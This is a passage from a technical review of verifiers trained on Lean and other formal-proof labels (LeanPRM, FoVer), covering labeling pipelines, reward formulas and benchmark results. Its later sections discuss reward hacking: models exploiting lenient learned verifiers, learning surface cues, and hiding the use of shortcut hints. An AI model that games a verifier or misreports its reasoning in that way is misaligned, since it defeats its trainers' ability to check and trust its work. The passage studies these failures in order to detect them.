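This arrangement would also improve coverage, because plans, abandoned attempts and changes of mind, which contain little for Lean to prove, can stay in the thinking. The presented solution would consist mostly of claims and inferences, so it would be more reasonable to treat an unproved step as a failure. However, the verdicts would then guarantee nothing about the thinking.

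Training doesn't completely separate the thinking from the summary. GRPO applies an answer's advantage to all of its tokens, including the thinking, so training still reinforces whatever thinking tends to come before a verified summary. The same network also writes both parts, so habits it learns for one could spread to the other.

PRoSFI's results may contain a sign of this. Chen and colleagues had the judge grade the "reasoning path", which in their appendix means the text between the thinking tags, though they use the term more loosely elsewhere. If the judge graded the thinking, rewarding the records also improved text that the checker never read. The model may have learned to reason more carefully, or to write its thinking in the style of its records. To find out which, researchers could give the model puzzles with a shortcut, such as a hint that reveals the answer, and measure how often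 it uses the shortcut and how often it reports doing so.

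## Experiments that train a separate verifier on Lean's labels

The systems described so far run a formal checker on every new solution. A verifier trained on Lean's labels needs Lean only once, when researchers label a fixed collection of proofs. It can then judge any step from its ordinary-language text alone, but it predicts whether the step is correct rather than proving it. The accuracy of these predictions depends on the quality of the labels and on how well the training carries over to reasoning that Lean never checked.

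### How LeanPRM labels a proof

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues started from theorems already stated in Lean. For each theorem, Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one proof attempt as a list of steps. Each step paired a sentence of ordinary mathematics with the Lean code that carries it out, so nobody had to translate a finished solution into Lean afterward.

The researchers never showed the model Lean's response, because they wanted genuine mistakes to label and the model would have used the feedback to repair its mistakes or would have given up. They always asked for a proof and never for an error, but said that a mathematically wrong attempt was acceptable. They also told the model not to hide the main argument inside one call to a tactic such as `nlinarith`, which could prove a conclusion without testing the reasoning in the sentence.

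Lean then compiled the proof. A second model read the steps and any error messages, and chose one of four outcomes:

- The proof compiles and its sentences match the code. Every step gets the label "correct".
- The proof fails because of a mathematical error. Steps before the first failure get "correct", and the failing step and all later ones get "incorrect".
- The proof fails only because of Lean syntax. The model may repair the code once without changing the mathematics, and Lean checks it again.
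- The statement is ill-posed, or the sentences and the code describe different mathematics. The pipeline discards the proof.

One training example shows what the labels mean. The theorem is that for every k ≥ 2 and every bound N, some number n greater than N divides the sum of the k-th powers of its own divisors. The model tried n = 1:

| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix a bound N. | Correct |
| 2. Try n = 1. | Correct |
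| 3. Two things remain to prove: 1 > N, and the divisibility. | Correct |
| 4. Attempt to prove 1 > N. | Incorrect |
| 5. The only divisor of 1 is 1, and 1 divides 1. | Incorrect |

The attempt can't succeed after step 2, but Lean accepts the choice of 1 and reports an error only when the model has to prove 1 > N. Step 5 is true, but it is labeled "incorrect" because it comes after the error. The position of the first error determines every label in a proof, so a thousand such labels contain much less information than a thousand separate judgments.

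### From 17,800 theorems to 10,634 proofs

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Theorem statements | About 17,800 |
| Proofs that received labels | 13,940 |
| Left after removing duplicates, empty proofs and revealing wording | 13,007 |
| Left after removing failures attributed to the Lean code | 10,634 |

About 60% of the theorems ended up with a usable proof. The final collection has 6,370 correct proofs and 4,264 incorrect ones, with 152,005 labeled steps. The last cut followed the audit described earlier, in which a judge found that most of the steps with faulty Lean code were mathematically sound.

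LeanPRM leaves out a whole proof if any of its steps can't be checked. This is safer in training data than in a reward, because the model that writes the proofs gains nothing from being vague. But the verifier learns only from mathematics that suits Lean. The theorems cover algebra, inequalities, number theory and existence problems, with some calculus and combinatorics. Geometry, the weakest field for Safe and HERMES, is not on the list. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues don't report the verifier's accuracy by branch of mathematics.

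Some steps may also be labeled "correct" without a proof. Of the proofs, 605 contain a placeholder (`sorry` or `admit`) or the tactic `native_decide`, which relies on compiled code that the kernel doesn't check. Lean accepts a step that uses a placeholder, so if the step comes before the proof's first error, it can be labeled "correct". The paper doesn't report how often this happens.

Another danger is that a proof's wording gives away its label. In data from an earlier procedure that was not blind, 55.2% of the incorrect proofs contained phrases such as "does not follow" that revealed the error in the step where it occurred, compared with 2.3% in the blind procedure. A filter removed these proofs by looking for particular phrases, but it missed the proof in the example above, in which the model called step 4 the "weak point" of its construction.

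A model can learn such cues without learning any mathematics. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so that its internal state after reading a short explanation would predict whether Lean accepts the accompanying proof. The predictions were right every time, but the explanations of accepted and rejected proofs came from separate pools of stock phrases, so the phrasing alone was enough to tell them apart.

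The verifier could also use a theorem's source to guess whether its proof is correct. About 75% of the proofs from NuminaMath-LEAN, one of the two main sources, are incorrect, while 94% of those from the other, Lean-Workbook, are correct. To prevent this, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues repeated the rarer kind of proof within each source until correct and incorrect proofs were equally common. Each incorrect Lean-Workbook proof therefore appears about 17 times, and the verifier sees few different errors on problems from that source.

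### Rewarding the verifier

The verifier reads the theorem and the sentences but not the Lean code. It writes out its reasoning, labels each step, and gives a verdict on the whole proof. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained it with GRPO, using the pipeline's labels as the reference answers.

Let R_c be the share of the correct steps that the verifier labels correct, and R_i the share of the incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. Let V be 1 if its overall verdict is right and 0 if not. For a proof with an error, the reward is

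R = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × V

For a correct proof, the reward is 1 if the verifier accepts every step and 0 otherwise, instead of R_c × R_i. An unreadable answer or a verdict that contradicts the step labels also receives a reward of 0.

In the paper's example, a proof has six steps and the first error is in step 5, so steps 5 and 6 are incorrect. A verifier that flags only step 6 recognizes all four correct steps and half of the incorrect ones. It earns 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. The same formula gives these rewards for other answers:

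| Steps flagged | R_c | R_i | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 6 only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| All six | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the two shares removes any benefit from giving every step the same label. It also makes the penalty for a misplaced flag depend on where the error is. If most of a proof is sound, as here, flagging one step too early is penalized less than flagging one step too late, so it is better to flag early when the error's location is uncertain.

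### Lean's labels against human labels

For the main comparison, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, once on LeanPRM and once on the human labels of PRM800K. Both versions had the same reward and the same number of updates. The last column gives the range for GPT-5.6 Sol and three Claude models (Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), which received the same instructions but no special training:

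| Benchmark | Untrained | Human labels | Lean labels | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 71.7–80.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 81.0–86.0 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 80.7–85.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 47.1–48.6 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 79.8–84.9 |

LeanPRM-Bench consists of 200 proofs held back from training, and its score is the share of proofs on which the verifier gets every label right. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench contain difficult proofs. Their scores average the verifier's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 50. PRMBench measures how often the verifier finds the first error. The ProcessBench score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

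Training on Lean's labels gave better results on four of the five benchmarks. The results on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are the most informative, because LeanPRM-Bench was made with the same pipeline and Claude models as the training data. Practice at mathematics doesn't explain the gains. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to solve problems instead, its accuracy on those problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but it became no better at checking proofs.

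The comparison with the untrained model overstates how much the verifier learned about mathematics. An unreadable answer counts as wrong, which is probably why the untrained model scored below 50 on Hard2Verify. Part of the verifier's improvement must come from learning to answer in the required format.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage over PRM800K comes from Lean. PRM800K consists of solutions to problems with a final answer, while LeanPRM consists of proofs written by much newer models. Training on proofs could help a verifier judge proofs regardless of where the labels come from. Testing this would require training a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model judge, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge they did not do. Such labels are practical to produce, since *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes a verifier trained on labels from agreement among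 several models, with people auditing the results. If similar labels worked as well on the LeanPRM proofs, there would be little reason to run Lean.

Model size made less difference than training. After 500 updates, the version with 0.6 billion parameters labeled 54.0% of the LeanPRM-Bench proofs perfectly, and the 8-billion version labeled 75.0% perfectly, almost the same as the 4-billion one. On Hard2Verify the 8-billion version did worse, scoring 66.7, partly because it gave unreadable answers for 9% of the proofs.

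### When the label is in the wrong place

On LeanPRM-Bench, the small trained verifier beat Claude Sonnet 5 and came close to GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed all four leading models by at least 8 points on Hard2Verify and at least 14 on IMO-GradingBench. The verifier has probably learned LeanPRM-Bench's labeling conventions, which the other models could only infer from their instructions. For example, if a proof stops too early, the benchmark labels the last step as the error.

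Some of the labels also look wrong. All four leading models disagreed with the labels on the same 26 proofs, and the paper presents one of these proofs as a success for a verifier trained for longer. The theorem to be proved is that any 1,985 distinct numbers with no prime factor above 25 include four whose product is a perfect fourth power. The proof first collects pairs of numbers whose product is a square. Lean rejected step 5, which counts the pairs, and the trained verifier flagged the same step. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol objected only at step 6.

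The argument in step 5 is sound. Each of the nine available primes can have an odd or an even exponent, which gives 2⁹ = 512 patterns. Whenever more than 512 numbers remain, two of them share a pattern, so their product is a square. Setting those two aside and repeating gives at least (n − 512)/2 pairs from n numbers.

The gap is in step 6, which replaces the pairs with the set of square roots of their products and assumes that the count stays the same. The pairs (1, 36) and (4, 9) both have the product 36, so the set contains only one entry, 6, for both. (The gap is easy to close, because two pairs with the same product already give four numbers whose product is a fourth power.) The two leading models therefore seem to have located the error more accurately than the label. The Lean code for step 5 already counts roots, while the sentence for that step counts pairs, and the second model did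 not detect this difference.

### The loss on ProcessBench

On ProcessBench, human labels raised the score by almost nine points and Lean's labels by less than one. The human-labeled dataset, PRM800K, had an advantage there because its solutions resemble the benchmark's. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think that most of the gap comes from a different definition of an error. Their labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, even if it is true. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. A verifier trained on Lean's labels might flag a step that states without justification that n² + n is always even, while ProcessBench would accept the step if the rest of the solution holds.

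They have not tested this explanation directly. In a longer training run, they counted how often the verifier flagged a step before the one ProcessBench marks as the first error. The count rose from 158 to 236 to 379 at three successive points. This fits the explanation, but the training data changed between the first two points.

Wrong labels would also teach a verifier to object too early. For each of the two most common types of mathematical error, the judge in the audit found that 43% of the flagged steps were sound. Reading a sample of the early flags could separate the two explanations. The convention would be the likelier cause if the flagged steps are true but unsupported, and bad labels would be if the steps are fully justified.

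### Choosing among proofs

A better verifier should be better at picking out a correct proof. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested this on the 30 problems of IMO-GradingBench, each with about 33 human-graded proofs. They drew 16 proofs of a problem and picked one at random from those the verifier accepted, or from all 16 if it accepted none.

The proof chosen by the verifier trained on Lean's labels was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the verifier trained on human labels and 32.4% for a random choice. Training on Lean's labels therefore gained 3.5 points over chance, or about one more correct choice per 30 problems. The verifier trained on human labels did little better than chance because it accepted about 79% of all proofs, although only 30% of all proofs were correct.

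The gain is smaller than the verifier's accuracy suggests. If the verifier classified correct and incorrect proofs equally well, at its average accuracy of 66.4%, about 46% of the proofs it accepted would be correct. One likely reason is that some problems have many more correct proofs than others. A verifier can raise its accuracy by rejecting more proofs of hard problems, but this doesn't help it choose between two proofs of the same problem.

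### Training on formal reasoning alone

In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had already trained verifiers on formal labels using a system called FoVer. They used only formal training examples, so they did not have to match sentences to code. The verifier learned to judge steps written in logical notation or in Isabelle's proof language, and they then tested it on ordinary language.

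Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote the solutions. Half of the 40,000 labeled steps come from logic exercises, which Z3 checked. In one exercise, a model confused two different symbols and concluded "not B" from "not BA", and Z3 showed that the conclusion doesn't follow. The other half come from Isabelle proofs about grade-school word problems. To check each step, the program replaced the other steps' proofs with `sorry`, so Isabelle checked it as if the rest were correct. A sound step after an error keeps the label "correct", unlike in LeanPRM.

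This design makes translation errors mostly harmless. In one training example, the Isabelle version of a word problem adds 2010 − 2022 + 2005 to a person's age, which makes no sense. The labels are still right because they concern only whether each formal step follows from the formal premises. However, checking steps separately can't detect when a solution makes a temporary assumption and never removes it, so Kamoi and colleagues left out logic problems that need such assumptions, including proofs by contradiction.

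The next table compares each model before and after this training. The first row gives the probability, in percent, that the verifier scores a random correct step above a random incorrect one. In the other rows, the verifier chose among seven solutions to each problem, and the figures are the share of right answers:

| Test | Llama: before | Llama: after | Qwen: before | Qwen: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
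| Ranking steps in ProcessBench | 67.4 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 85.8 |
| Mathematics (four benchmarks) | 53.0 | 54.7 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Logic in ordinary language (two) | 48.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (two) | 47.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Schedules, swapped objects and word sorting | 74.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 70.7 |

Training on formal steps clearly helped both models judge steps in ordinary language. As with LeanPRM, the benefit was much smaller when the models chose among solutions to math problems. Llama also improved on tasks far from its training data, but Qwen hardly did. Kamoi and colleagues suggest that the skill transfers well because the verifier answers "correct" or "incorrect" whether the step is formal or not.

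Their controls also leave open whether the labels needed to be so accurate. On mathematics, they compared FoVer only with the same models before training. They compared it with verifiers trained on PRM800K or on sampled continuations only on tasks outside mathematics, for which most of those verifiers were not built. Training on 10,000 steps worked about as well as training on all 40,000. This would make sense if training mainly taught the models how to use knowledge they already had, in which case less accurate labels might have worked nearly as well.

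FoVer's gain on ProcessBench seems to conflict with LeanPRM's poor result there, but the two papers used different measures. If a verifier becomes stricter about every step, FoVer's measure doesn't change, because the steps keep the same ranking. LeanPRM's measure does change, because it depends on which step the verifier marks as the first error. FoVer's verifier did become too strict in at least one case. One solution harmlessly rounded 245/45 to 5.44 to find an integer below it, and training lowered the verifier's score for that step from 1.00 to 0.68.

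Formal labels can also come from outside logic and mathematics. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli generate them from problems written in a formal planning language.

### Using the trained verifier as a reward

Neither LeanPRM nor FoVer includes an experiment that uses the verifier's scores to reward a reasoning model. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues list this as future work, both for training models that write proofs and for giving feedback on proofs that people find too hard to check.

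Other verifiers already provide rewards in reinforcement learning. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a language model checks each step several times, and its combined judgments are used as labels to train the verifier that provides the reward. In *QED-Nano* (2026), a small model is trained to write proofs in ordinary language, and the general-purpose model GPT-OSS-20B grades each one. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) largely follows the reward design of DeepSeekMath-V2, an earlier system with a learned proof verifier. A verifier trained on Lean's labels could replace the grader in such a setup, and a direct comparison would show whether the labels make it harder to fool.

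*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that learned verifiers in general are as opaque and as easy to exploit as the reward models that exact checks were meant to replace. Training the verifier on Lean's labels doesn't remove this problem, because the neural network, not Lean, scores the model being trained.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied such exploitation on a task where they could compute the true reward. Their models had to give reasons for decisions under a formal access policy, and a program could list every valid set of reasons. The researchers weakened the checker in seven ways, for example by replacing it with a language model judge, and trained models against each version while the exact checker scored every answer. They could predict how a run would go wrong by auditing the weakened checker and measuring,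 in a short trial, how often it gave the maximum reward.

The main danger, named in the title of their paper, is a verifier that accepts too much. The verifier trained on PRM800K would be a risky reward for proof writing, since it accepted 79% of proofs when 30% were correct. Training on Lean's labels seems to make a verifier err toward strictness, which is safer but could penalize true, briefly stated steps that mathematicians accept.

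During such training, Lean could still check a sample of the steps that the verifier accepts, after a program translates them. If Lean refuted a growing share of these steps, the model would probably be learning to exploit the verifier. This test would take far less computation than checking every step, but it would miss exploitation that occurs only in steps Lean can't express.
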